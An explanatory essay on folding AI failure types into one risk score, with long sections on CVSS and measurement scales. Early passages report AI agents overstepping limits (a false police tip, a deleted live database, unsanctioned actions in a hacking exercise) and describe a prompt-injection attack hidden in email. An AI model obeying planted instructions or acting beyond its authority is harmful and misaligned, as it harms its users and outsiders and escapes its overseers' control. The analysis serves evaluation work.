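# Combining different AI model failures into one risk score, and what is lost

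## What is being combined, and what the combined score is for

Organisations that test AI models look for several kinds of harmful behaviour, each with its own test and unit of measurement. Many then combine the results into one number, grade or colour, so that readers can quickly see which model is safer or which problem is worse. The practice is older than AI. Statisticians have long given whole countries a single score for competitiveness or technological progress, and have disagreed for just as long about whether they should.

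A *failure type* is a kind of harmful behaviour that testers measure separately. Bias, data leakage, hijacking and unauthorised action are enough to show why failure types are difficult to combine into one score.

### Four failure types and their units

A model shows bias when it treats people differently because of a group they belong to, and belonging to that group has no bearing on the task. Suppose a firm uses a model to shortlist job applications. Testers submit the same 1,000 applications twice, changing only the names, and the model shortlists 300 under names common in one ethnic group and 240 under names common in another. The usual measure is the gap between the groups' shortlisting rates, here six percentage points. An applicant could not detect this bias from one rejection letter, because it shows up only when the groups are compared.

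Data leakage means that private information reaches someone with no right to it. Testers send the model many probing questions and report the share that draw out private data. If 12 of 1,000 questions to a bank's chatbot return details of another customer's account, the rate is 1.2%. Leaks can also happen outside the model. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, lists a case in which search engines indexed share links, exposing more than 100,000 chatbot conversations. Probing the model would not have found this leak, because the weakness was in the product built around the model.

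Hijacking is making a model follow instructions that an attacker has planted in material it reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI assistant to check for urgent email. One message, disguised as marketing, contains an instruction to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant obeys, the summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline.

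The unit here is the attack success rate, which is successful attacks divided by attempts. In a public competition with 464 participants, it ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, across 13 models that were current at the time. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also kept it hidden from the user. Attackers could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound, not as the frequency of attacks in the world. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded with 8,648, so the overall success rate was 3.2% if measured against attempts but 12.8% if measured against submissions.

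An unauthorised action is an act by an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that goes beyond what its user or operator allowed. It can happen without an attacker. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police system flagged the message as spam and no detective saw it. The model had been inventing and performing example tasks on random webpages. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and buying things but did not mention forms, so it is debatable whether it broke a rule. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) still lists submitting a sensitive form when the model "should not have" as one of the unintended actions. A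 clearer example is a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

Testers can count unauthorised actions per thousand tasks, but the figure depends heavily on which tasks they use. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks around documented cases and tested various models and settings on them, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, and more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, which the UK's AI Security Institute ran with the model's cyber safeguards off.

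Those rates can be compared with the result of Anthropic's search of roughly 481 million transcripts, most of them from quite different work. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four break-ins to outside systems, or about one in 120 million transcripts, and nothing else as severe. The search did not cover the British exercise. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) gives another kind of figure, based on complaints from users. Agents going beyond the scope of the task make up 7.5% of the reported failures, and nobody knows how many tasks went well.

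| Failure type | Usual unit | Who bears the harm | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Gap between groups, in percentage points | People whom the model judges | Ordinary use |
| Data leakage | Share of probes that reveal private data | People whose data the system holds | A prying question, or a flaw in the product |
| Hijacking | Successful attacks divided by attempts | Mostly the agent's own user | Text planted by an attacker |
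| Unauthorised action | Unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks | The user, or outsiders such as a police department | The agent's own way of doing the task |

The measurements don't establish how much weight a six-point gap in shortlisting should get relative to a 3.2% attack success rate, so anyone who wants a single score has to choose the weights.

### Scores, rules, profiles and dashboards

A *composite score* is one number computed from several separate measurements, using a formula called the *aggregation rule*. The standard manual, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), defines a composite as individual indicators compiled into a single index "on the basis of an underlying model". Here "model" means a theory of how the parts make up the whole, and no agreed theory of this kind exists for AI failures.

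*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) contains a complete aggregation rule for "skills", the add-ons that extend what an agent can do. An AI judge rates each skill from 0 to 3 on five dimensions: how far its instructions might lead the agent astray, how sensitive its data are, how irreversible its actions are, how widely damage could spread, and how much worse things get when skills work in a chain. The rule is

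score = (2 × instructions + 1.5 × data + 1.5 × irreversibility + 2 × spread + 2 × chaining) / 2.7.

Dividing by 2.7 puts the result between 0 and 10, to match CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. A score up to 3.9 is labelled "benign", 4.0 to 6.9 "suspicious", and 7.0 or more "malicious". A skill with the worst possible rating on data and on irreversibility, and 0 on everything else, scores (4.5 + 4.5) / 2.7, or 3.3, and is labelled benign. The paper's reason for the lower weights is that sensitive data and irreversible actions make an attack worse but do not themselves give an attacker a way in. That reasoning is defensible for attacks, but it applies poorly to an agent that deletes the wrong database when no attacker is involved.

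*AgentCanary* (2026), a test suite for agents, partly accounts for the cause of a failure. Its score is a weighted sum of the safety of the outcome, the agent's awareness of the threat, and its usefulness. When the failure arises from the agent itself, there is no outside threat to notice, so only the safety of the outcome counts toward the score.

A *profile* shows separate measurements side by side without combining them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) publish one in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, with twelve measures of how dependably agents behave. They also compute an overall average, but they exclude safety from it because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine on average. A *dashboard* shows several results on one screen, often with a composite score on top. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk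 Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes one such composite, the EuroSafeAI index.

### What people do with the number

Whether a composite is any good depends on what somebody means to do with it, and there are at least four possibilities.

One use of a combined score is to compare models. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), which presents a model built for content safety, describes its composite scores as concise summaries for this purpose. A buyer choosing between two products needs to know only which one scores better.

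Choosing what to fix is a different task because it means comparing the failures of a single system. An engineer who knows only that the model scored 2.25 can't tell where to start, and needs a score for each problem. *AURA* (2025), a method for rating the risk of an agent's actions, measures both how high the risk is and how unevenly it is spread, and recommends putting the strongest safeguards where both the weight and the score are high.

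A decision on release requires a fixed threshold, because a model can be safer than its rival and still be too dangerous to deploy. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should commit to having safeguards of a stated strength if a measure of danger reaches a stated level, and to pausing development or deployment if they cannot. Rabanser and colleagues likewise treat any worsening in safety as a hard constraint.

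A combined score can also inform the public. Stelling and colleagues produced one for each of twelve AI companies by grading their published safety policies against 65 weighted criteria. They expect regulators, investors, campaigners and businesses that build on the models to use the scores. Anthropic ranked first with 34%, which might well fail a fixed standard. A newspaper reader who sees only "first" will not know whether the score was meant to compare companies or to test them against a standard.

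### Two models

In an invented example, an evaluator has tested two models, A and B, and rates each failure type from 1 (minor) to 5 (grave).

| | Bias | Leakage | Hijacking | Unauthorised action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 |

Lower is better, so A's average of 2.0 looks safer than the other model's 2.25, whatever the model will be used for. But a company that relies on the average to choose an assistant to read its incoming email will get A, which is highly vulnerable to hijacking. A company that wants a model to summarise its own archived reports, where no attacker can plant anything, may be right to prefer A.

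### The argument, and the case against it

The complaint against composite scores, put as carefully as possible, has three premises:

1. People use the score to order actions: which model to buy, which flaw to fix first, which release to hold back.
2. That order depends on choices that the evidence does not settle.
3. The number hides those choices.

If all three hold, a composite can lead people to direct money and attention to the wrong place while looking like a finding. The uses above are good evidence that people do act on the ranking. An evaluator must choose which failures to include, how to turn a rate into a rating, how much each rating counts, and whether to average at all. Test results constrain some of these choices, but they cannot determine how many biased shortlists are as bad as one hijacked inbox. A JRC (2005) report on building composites found that presenting the same information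 in different ways can influence the policy message.

The claim that a combined score hides information also has some support. The OECD, which uses composites itself, concedes that readers often misinterpret them because they cannot see how the number was calculated. When Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 people who had tried their dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. This result is suggestive at most, because the survey used a small convenience sample and asked people to judge their own understanding.

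A serious reply from defenders of composite scores is that buyers have to weigh failures against each other anyway. A buyer who receives separate profiles of models A and B still has to pick one, and that means deciding whether hijacking matters more than bias. Without published weights, buyers use their own, which may change from day to day or favour the vendor with the better sales team, and nobody can check them. A published formula applies the same weights to every model, and critics can recompute the score or substitute their own weights to show what changes.

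The paper on agent skills, for example, prints its scoring formula, so anyone can work out that the rule passes a skill with the worst ratings for data and irreversibility. If a panel of experts had approved the same skill on instinct, their reasoning would have been much harder to find and dispute. Stelling and colleagues go further and give a score, supporting quotations and reasons for all 780 pairings of company and criterion, so readers have what they need to dispute the 34%.

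The JRC handbook also lists some practical advantages of composites. They condense a complicated subject, are easier to read than many separate indicators, and allow comparison over time. The handbook describes an ongoing dispute between "aggregators", who think a single score can capture something real and gets the attention of the press and policymakers, and "non-aggregators", who would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they find the weighting arbitrary. It leaves the dispute open.

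This reply seriously weakens the claim that the number hides the choices. The choices are hidden only when someone reports the number without its formula, and better publication could fix much of that. The reply is less effective against the claim that the evidence does not settle the order, because a formula can be consistent and open to audit and still use the wrong weights.

An evaluator can check how much the choice of rule matters in a given case. The handbook tells builders to recompute a composite under other weights and aggregation rules to see whether the ranking holds. If A came out ahead of B under every defensible rule, the choice would hardly matter. It does matter here, because scoring each model by its worst rating instead of its average gives A a 5 and B a 3.

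## CVSS: how its severity number is made and what tests of it found

Software security has had a composite score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for about twenty years. CVSS rates the severity of each software flaw from 0 to 10, where severity means how bad the consequences would be if somebody exploited the flaw. Companies with more flaws than they can repair sort them by this score. Because the formula and the flaws are public, researchers have been able to test whether two people give the same flaw the same score, and whether attackers are more likely to target flaws with higher scores.

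A US government advisory council commissioned CVSS in 2003 and presented it in 2004 (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022, *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*). The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit, has owned CVSS since 2005, and its CVSS committee maintains it. FIRST released version 2 in 2007, version 3.0 in 2015, version 3.1 in 2019 and version 4.0 in 2023.

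A new version of CVSS can change a flaw's score even when the flaw itself hasn't changed. Heartbleed, which came to light in 2014, let strangers read the memory of web servers. *Desperately Seeking Severity* (Manion, 2017) gives its score as 5.0 under version 2 and 7.5 under version 3, which moves it from medium to high severity.

### Eight answers and a formula

Most research on CVSS concerns version 3, whose two releases, 3.0 and 3.1, use the same formula. To produce the main score, called the base score, an analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions, known as metrics. Every answer except the one about scope corresponds to a fixed number.

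| Metric | What the analyst decides | Answers and their numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attack needs preparation | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What account the attacker needs | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Whether a user must do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
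| Scope | Whether damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or changed (switches the formula) |
| Confidentiality | How much data the attacker can read | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Availability | How far the attacker can stop the service | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The eight answers can combine in 2,592 ways, but there are only 101 possible scores from 0.0 to 10.0, which means that many quite different flaws get the same score. The score comes with a vector, a line of abbreviations that records the eight answers. The vector is a small profile that a reader can decode to see exactly what went into the composite.

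When scope is unchanged, the formula is

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

base score = exploitability + impact,

where C, I and A are the numbers for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The total stops at 10 and rounds up to one decimal place. If the impact is 0, the base score is 0 too, however easy the attack.

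For example, anyone on the internet might be able to exploit a flaw at will, without an account or a click from any user, and see all the data. The flaw's exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89, and its impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60. Before rounding, these add up to 7.48, so the score is 7.5, the same as Heartbleed's. In the next table, the attack is equally easy and only the damage changes.

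| What the attack does | Impact | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| Exposes all the data | 3.60 | 7.5 |
| Halts the service and leaves the data alone | 3.60 | 7.5 |
| Exposes all the data and lets the attacker alter it | 5.18 | 9.1 |
| Does all of these things | 5.87 | 9.8 |
| Makes the output biased, with no effect on C, I or A | 0 | 0.0 |

Exposure and stoppage get the same score because the committee chose to give total loss of confidentiality and total loss of availability the same weight, 0.56. A clinic would probably rather lose its booking page for a day than have its patient records published, while an emergency call centre might prefer the opposite. The base score deliberately leaves out such differences. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* defines the score as covering qualities of a flaw that stay constant across users' environments, assuming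 the "reasonable worst case impact".

The zero for bias also reflects the decision to count only losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A hiring model that shortlists fewer applicants from one ethnic group leaks nothing and keeps running. An analyst could stretch "integrity" to cover the skewed shortlist, which would raise the score to 5.3 for a low loss of integrity or 7.5 for a high one. But the metric covers what an attacker can tamper with, and here there is no attacker. On the ordinary reading, even severe discrimination scores zero, the same as no flaw.

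Scope makes the formula more complicated. If the damage crosses a security boundary, the sum is multiplied by 1.08, the numbers for privileges change, and impact becomes

7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15,

where ISS is the expression in square brackets above. The flaw that exposes all the data then scores 8.6 instead of 7.5. So a single yes-or-no answer is worth 1.1 points here, and it happens to be the answer that analysts find hardest to agree on.

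### Where the numbers came from

FIRST's specification doesn't explain the 8.22, the 0.62 or the fifteenth power, but Mell and colleagues describe how the committee arrived at them. In 2014 and 2015, its members took a set of real flaws, wrote out the vector for each, and labelled its severity from low to critical. Each label had a target range of scores, and the committee then hired mathematicians to find a formula that would put every vector in its range.

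There were five labels but only four ranges, so the mathematicians could place a "medium-low" flaw in either low or medium, whichever fitted better. Even so, they could not make every vector fit. FIRST therefore published a tolerance of 0.5 points, the furthest that any labelled vector landed from the edge of its proper range. It did not publish the data outsiders would need to repeat the exercise.

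The formula is therefore a curve fitted to a committee's judgements. Fitted curves are common, but this origin limits what the score can support. For example, the 0.62 for "user interaction required" does not come from a count of how often users fall for a trick.

### What version 4.0 changed

Version 4.0 dropped Scope. Analysts now rate the damage to the flawed system and the damage to other systems separately, so they give six impact ratings instead of three. A new metric, Attack Requirements, records conditions in the target that must hold for the attack to work.

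Version 4.0 also changed how the score is computed. With all the optional metrics included, there are about 15 million possible vectors. FIRST (2023) grouped them into 270 sets, asked experts to compare vectors from different sets, and used the comparisons to rank the sets by severity. Analysts look up the score in a table that reflects this ranking. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a security response team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has built version 4.0 into its decision software, but the software gives only the severity band, such as "high", and not the numerical score.

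The lookup table partly addresses the complaint about unexplained constants, because the committee now starts from a ranking and does not have to assign a value such as 0.62 to "low" privileges. The ranking is still expert opinion. A biased output that causes none of the six kinds of damage still scores 0. New supplemental metrics record further information but do not affect the score.

### Severity used as risk

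The best-known critique of CVSS is *Towards Improving CVSS*, which Jonathan Spring, Art Manion and three colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute published in 2018. According to *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024), its two main criticisms are that companies use the base score directly as a measure of risk, although it measures only severity, and that the formula has no empirical or theoretical justification.

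Risk depends on how likely an attack is and on what the organisation would lose. A flaw scored 9.8 may matter less on a disconnected test machine than one scored 5.3 on the payroll server. Manion, who has contributed to CVSS, ranks loss as the most important factor in risk, threat second and the flaw itself last, and calls the base score "nearly irrelevant" to overall risk.

CVSS has optional metrics for adjusting the base score. One group covers changes over time, such as the appearance of attack code, and another covers the user's own environment. In Manion's figures for version 2, 47% of the flaws that CERT/CC scored were rated high on the base score alone. After analysts added both kinds of information, only 8% were rated high, and the share rated low rose from 8% to 62%.

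The criticism of the formula is that it does arithmetic on ratings that give only an order. In a later article, Spring and colleagues compared this to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6".

The maintainers reply that the base score was never meant to stand for risk. FIRST's user guide for version 3.1 says that CVSS measures severity, that nobody should use it alone to assess risk, and that organisations should also consider factors such as monetary losses and the threat of injury. This is convincing as a defence of the documentation but less so as a defence of the system, because so many people use the score in the way the guide warns against. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that 59% used it to set priorities and 56% in risk assessment, but only 55% used the optional scores at work. Manion adds that the optional metric for attack code hardly helps, because it multiplies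 the score by 1.0 if a worm is spreading or if nobody has filled the metric in, and by 0.94 if only a demonstration exists.

The same user guide describes a well-known case in which a CVSS score triggers a decision. Since 2007, the payment card industry's security standard has required merchants that process cards to show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. Under the version 3.1 formula, a flaw that leaks some data to anyone on the internet scores 5.3, so the merchant fails. If an attacker needs an ordinary account on the machine itself to exploit the flaw, it scores 3.3 and the merchant passes. This ordering seems reasonable, but the cut-off is the same whether the leaked data are card numbers or a shop's opening hours, unless somebody has adjusted the score for the merchant's environment.

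A fixed cut-off also has advantages. A merchant can't argue that its own flaws are special, and an auditor can check compliance quickly. The payment card industry may well have preferred a crude rule that everyone follows to a better one that each merchant would interpret for itself. These are reasons to have a fixed cut-off, but they don't show that 4.0 is the right one.

### The formula against its makers' opinion

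Mell and colleagues tested whether the formula at least reproduces the kind of judgement it was based on. The study's twelve experts were all members of the CVSS committee. One of them, Spring, was also the study's second author and had been lead author on the 2018 critique.

The researchers used the 66 most common vectors in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's public catalogue of software flaws. These covered 90% of the 73,446 flaws with version 3.1 scores in January 2021. A program showed each expert pairs of vectors and asked whether the two were equally severe or one was more severe, or much more severe. The experts were told to go by their own opinion, not by existing scores. They took 3.5 hours on average. One expert entered every comparison backwards, so the researchers reversed those answers.

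On average, two experts gave different answers on 22.5% of the pairs, and on 14.4% they ranked the pair in opposite orders. A voting procedure merged the twelve rankings into one with 16 levels. The researchers then searched for scores that respected the merged ranking and stayed as close as possible to the official ones. The official scores differed from these scores by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. All but one of the 66 vectors were in the right severity band.

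This is good evidence that the formula reflects what the committee thinks. But the test of the numbers was fairly lenient, because many sets of scores would fit the ranking and the researchers picked one of the nearest. Nobody has formally tested the other 2,430 vectors with a score above zero. The scores were compared only with the opinions of the people who maintain CVSS, so even a perfect result would not have shown that flaws scoring 9 do more harm than flaws scoring 6.

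Mell and colleagues also agree with the critics that this kind of arithmetic is invalid in most cases. They defend it in CVSS only if people use the scores to rank flaws. Under that defence, a team may repair a flaw scored 8 before one scored 4, but it may not treat the first as twice as bad or average the two scores.

### The same flaw, scored by different people

The formula always turns the same eight answers into the same score, but people supply the answers. A co-chair of the CVSS committee told SecurityWeek that the primary goal was a "deterministic and repeatable" way to score severity. Wunder and colleagues tested how repeatable the scoring is by asking 196 people, who had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average, to each score four flaws from written descriptions. They chose common types of flaw that experienced analysts had said caused disputes.

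Participants split about 60 to 40 on scope for each of the five flaws where the researchers examined it. One participant said that asking ten people about scope would give "10 coin tosses". Participants also disagreed about user interaction. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code in a web page, and the code runs in the browser of everyone who visits. FIRST's examples count visiting the page as user interaction, and 58% of participants agreed.

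These disagreements change the score even when analysts agree about what the flaw does. Suppose such a flaw causes a low loss of confidentiality and integrity, and the attack is otherwise as easy as possible. Under FIRST's guidance, the flaw requires user interaction and changes scope, so it scores 6.1. An analyst who decides that visiting a page doesn't count as user interaction gets 7.2, which is high instead of medium. An analyst who accepts the interaction but sees no change of scope gets 5.4.

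Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two flaws they had scored before, mixed in with two new ones. Of these participants, 68% gave at least one of the two repeated flaws a different severity rating. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) differed from the original.

Two of the four repeated items were doubtful cases for CVSS, such as a server that reveals its software version, which helps an attacker but does no damage by itself. Leaving them out makes little difference, because 25 of the remaining 59 ratings changed. But people had already disagreed a good deal about the other two flaws in the first survey, so the rate of change for an ordinary flaw may be lower. The 59 participants were also volunteers.

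Years of working with CVSS had no measurable effect on how often people chose the answers the researchers considered correct, but consulting the official documents while scoring did improve results. About 30% of participants had never read those documents. Clearer questions might therefore help more than better training, and version 4.0's removal of the Scope metric looks like a sensible response.

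One participant admitted to arbitrarily choosing "physical" as the attack vector to force the score down to low. This person already had a view of how bad the flaw was and chose an input to match it. Publishing the formula can't prevent this, but publishing the CVSS vector makes it possible to catch. Most participants still called CVSS useful. One wrote, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring."

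### Four systems on the same 600 flaws

Even if everyone gave each flaw the same score, a team that sorts its repairs by CVSS would still be assuming that the most severe flaws should be fixed first. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the CVSS ranking with those from three other systems, using 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed in its monthly security releases between April and July 2024.

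One of the alternatives was the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which also belongs to FIRST. EPSS uses machine learning to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It does not estimate damage. Its inputs include the flaw's age, its description, online mentions and whether attack code exists, and it updates daily. Another was the Exploitability Index, a machine-learned score from 0 to 10 that is separate from the Microsoft rating of the same name. The last was SSVC, a decision tree that outputs a recommended action.

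Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four systems. Four lists of exactly 100, drawn at random from 600 flaws, would share fewer than one on average, so there is some agreement, but not much. CVSS gave so many flaws the same score that its "top 20" contained 198 of them. Such ties make overlaps more likely, and they leave a repair team unable to tell from the scores which flaws to fix first.

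EPSS and CVSS answer different questions, and a flaw can be severe but of no interest to attackers, so disagreement alone doesn't show that any of the systems is wrong. Koscinski and colleagues therefore also looked at the 13 flaws in their sample of 600 that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to have been exploited.

| System | What it estimates | Ratings of the 13 exploited flaws |
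|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Severity | 12 at 7.0 or above, 3 of them at 9.0 or above |
| Exploitability Index | Likelihood of exploitation | 6 between 7 and 8, the other 7 between 4 and 7 |
| EPSS | Probability of exploitation within 30 days | 1 above 0.7, 9 below 0.1, 3 without a score |
| SSVC | What to do about the flaw | All 13 in the most urgent category, or 8, or none, depending on how important the affected system is |

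CVSS seems to do well here, but it put more than half of all 600 flaws in its top three bands, from 7 upwards. A system that marks most flaws as urgent will catch most of the ones that matter, but it will also create a great deal of work. EPSS had the opposite problem, with only four flaws in its top three occupied bands. The SSVC result doesn't test prediction, because the researchers set its "actively exploited" answer by looking the flaws up in the same CISA list. The comparison also rests on only 13 cases.

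In a larger test of EPSS alone, Koscinski and colleagues looked up any monthly scores that the 1,226 flaws then on the CISA list had received before they were listed. Only 19.9% had ever reached a probability of 0.5, and 22.4% had no earlier score. Of the flaws with an earlier score, about a quarter had reached 0.5.

The researchers conclude that EPSS underperforms, and anyone who waits for a score of 0.5 before acting will miss most exploited flaws. But 0.5 is a high threshold for an event as rare as exploitation in a given month. A flaw with a probability of 0.1 could still be far more likely to be exploited than the typical flaw and belong near the top of the repair queue. Judging EPSS as a way to order repairs also requires knowing how many unexploited flaws scored higher than the exploited ones, and this test included only exploited flaws.

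### A power-grid network

In *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and IronMiner on industrial equipment. IronMiner is a commercial threat score from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which employs some of the researchers. They built a simplified reconstruction of the network involved in a 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine that cut off power to as many as 225,000 customers. Their dataset has 659 records of flaws in the network's systems and software.

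The two older versions of CVSS gave noticeably different scores to the same flaws. On the 113 flaws scored under both, version 3 averaged 7.55 and version 2 averaged 6.37. The typical gap for a single flaw was 1.52 points, and the largest was 5.70. The rankings were closer than the scores, with rank correlations of 0.86 for the exploitability part and 0.82 for the impact part (1 would mean identical order). This fits the view that CVSS is safer for ranking flaws than for measuring their severity.

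IronMiner's average was 7.55, the same as CVSS version 3's. But its scores were more spread out and correlated only moderately with CVSS, so a manager who saw only the averages would have been misled about how similar the two sets of scores were. SSVC put 621 of the 659 records in its least urgent category. The median EPSS probability for the 113 flaws was 0.03 over 30 days, but 0.35 when the researchers extended it to a year by assuming a constant monthly risk. Power companies can take a long time to replace equipment, so the yearly figure may be more relevant to them.

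Hellsten and colleagues set out to study how the choice of scoring system affects the defence of a whole network. They report only distributions and correlations, so they have not shown that any operator would have protected the Ukrainian grid better with one system than with another.

Hellsten and colleagues respond to the disagreement between scoring systems by proposing a new composite, a weighted sum of CVSS, EPSS and a number assigned to each SSVC action. Koscinski and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson. They warn that averaging such systems may amplify the confusion, and would rather have organisations interpret each score in light of their own circumstances. Their position seems stronger on the present evidence. The proposed sum has not been validated, as Hellsten and colleagues acknowledge. As printed, it also adds a probability between 0 and 1 to scores that run up to 10,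 so with equal weights EPSS could hardly affect the result. Rescaling EPSS would easily fix this, but how much to weigh the likelihood of an attack against its severity would remain a matter of choice.

### Attacks on language models

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested whether CVSS could be applied to AI, using 56 published attacks against language models. The attacks included hijacking, model theft, and jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules. Three language models, including GPT-4o, rated each attack under CVSS and three other systems, and the researchers reviewed the models' reasoning.

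The scores varied little from one attack to another. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that many of the questions, especially those with fixed answer choices like CVSS's, do not suit such attacks. They call for new metrics made for language models.

The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Similar scores are a defect only if the attacks differ in severity, and the study had no independent measure of that. The lack of variation might also come from the 2024 language models that did the scoring. The researchers checked these models on nine ordinary software flaws with official ratings, and the models reproduced the CVSS vector exactly for seven. That is reassuring only about ordinary flaws, where CVSS already works best.

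The formula itself gives better grounds for doubt. Data leakage fits CVSS reasonably well, since it is a loss of confidentiality. When an agent deletes a database on its own initiative, it destroys data and stops a service, so the impact can be scored, but half of the metrics concern how hard an attacker has to work, and this failure has no attacker. Bias scores zero, so if an evaluator scored all four failure types with CVSS, it would always come last, whatever the tests had found. AIVSS, an extension of CVSS for AI agents, is one attempt to add what is missing.

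### The National Vulnerability Database stops scoring most flaws

Most users have looked up CVSS scores in the NVD, which the US standards agency NIST runs. In April 2026 NIST decided to stop scoring most new flaws. The number of newly published flaws had been rising for years. Koscinski and colleagues report 25,059 for 2022 and 29,004 for 2024.

More of the scores that people use will now have to come from software vendors or from the users themselves. Vendors have done this before. Microsoft's security team rated all 600 flaws in the comparison of four systems, and the NVD republished those ratings. Some participants in the survey by Wunder and colleagues complained that the NVD did not follow the CVSS guidelines strictly, but one central scorer can at least interpret the questions the same way for every company's products. With many scorers, the same kind of flaw may get a 6.1 from one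 vendor and a 7.2 from another, and vendors have an obvious interest in giving the lower score.

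## Ordinal ratings and the arithmetic done on them

One objection to CVSS is that it does arithmetic on ratings that give only an order. The same objection applies to the averages of 2.0 and 2.25 for models A and B. Whether those averages can rank the two models depends on what the numbers on the scale mean.

### Four kinds of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensations such as loudness could be measured. After seven years its members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" meant. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed that measuring means assigning numbers to things according to a rule, and that different rules produce four kinds of scale. The scales differ in how freely the numbers can be changed without losing information.

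| Scale | What the numbers convey | Changes that lose nothing | Example | Suitable summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which class a thing belongs to | Swapping labels | Numbers on football shirts | Most common class |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Median |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Mean |
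| Ratio | All of that, and ratios | Multiplying by a positive number | Length, or a count of eggs | Mean, and "twice as much" |

An attack success rate is on a ratio scale, so a model with a rate of 8% is hijacked twice as often in that test as a model with a rate of 4%. A rating from 1 to 5 is ordinal unless somebody has shown that the steps are equal. An evaluator who converts 8% into a 4 and 4% into a 3 gets ratings that look comparable with those for bias, but loses the information that one rate was double the other.

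*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains Stevens's argument that researchers should use only statistics that do not change when they switch between equally legitimate sets of numbers. In this tradition, a statement about measurements is *meaningful*, in a technical sense, if it stays true under every permitted relabelling of the scale. With ordinal ratings, "Model A has the lower average" may not be meaningful in this sense, because its truth may depend on which labels were chosen.

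### Models A and B with new labels

The evaluator could have labelled the five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead of 1 to 5 without changing their order or running a new test.

| | Bias | Leakage | Hijacking | Unauthorised action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 4.75 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |

B now ranks as the safer model. A is one step better on three failure types, at level 1 rather than level 2, and two steps worse on hijacking, at level 5 rather than level 3. A has the lower average only if going from level 3 to level 5 is less than three times as bad as going from level 1 to level 2. It is twice as bad with the original labels and twelve times as bad with the new ones. The ratings record only the order of the levels, so they cannot show which set of labels is closer to the truth.

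Some comparisons hold under any order-preserving relabelling. A's median rating is at the lowest level and B's is one level up, so A has the better median. With four ratings, the median is usually the mean of the middle two, which is safe here only because those two are equal. B has the better worst rating. Both comparisons are meaningful, but they favour different models, so an evaluator still has to decide which one matters for the purpose at hand.

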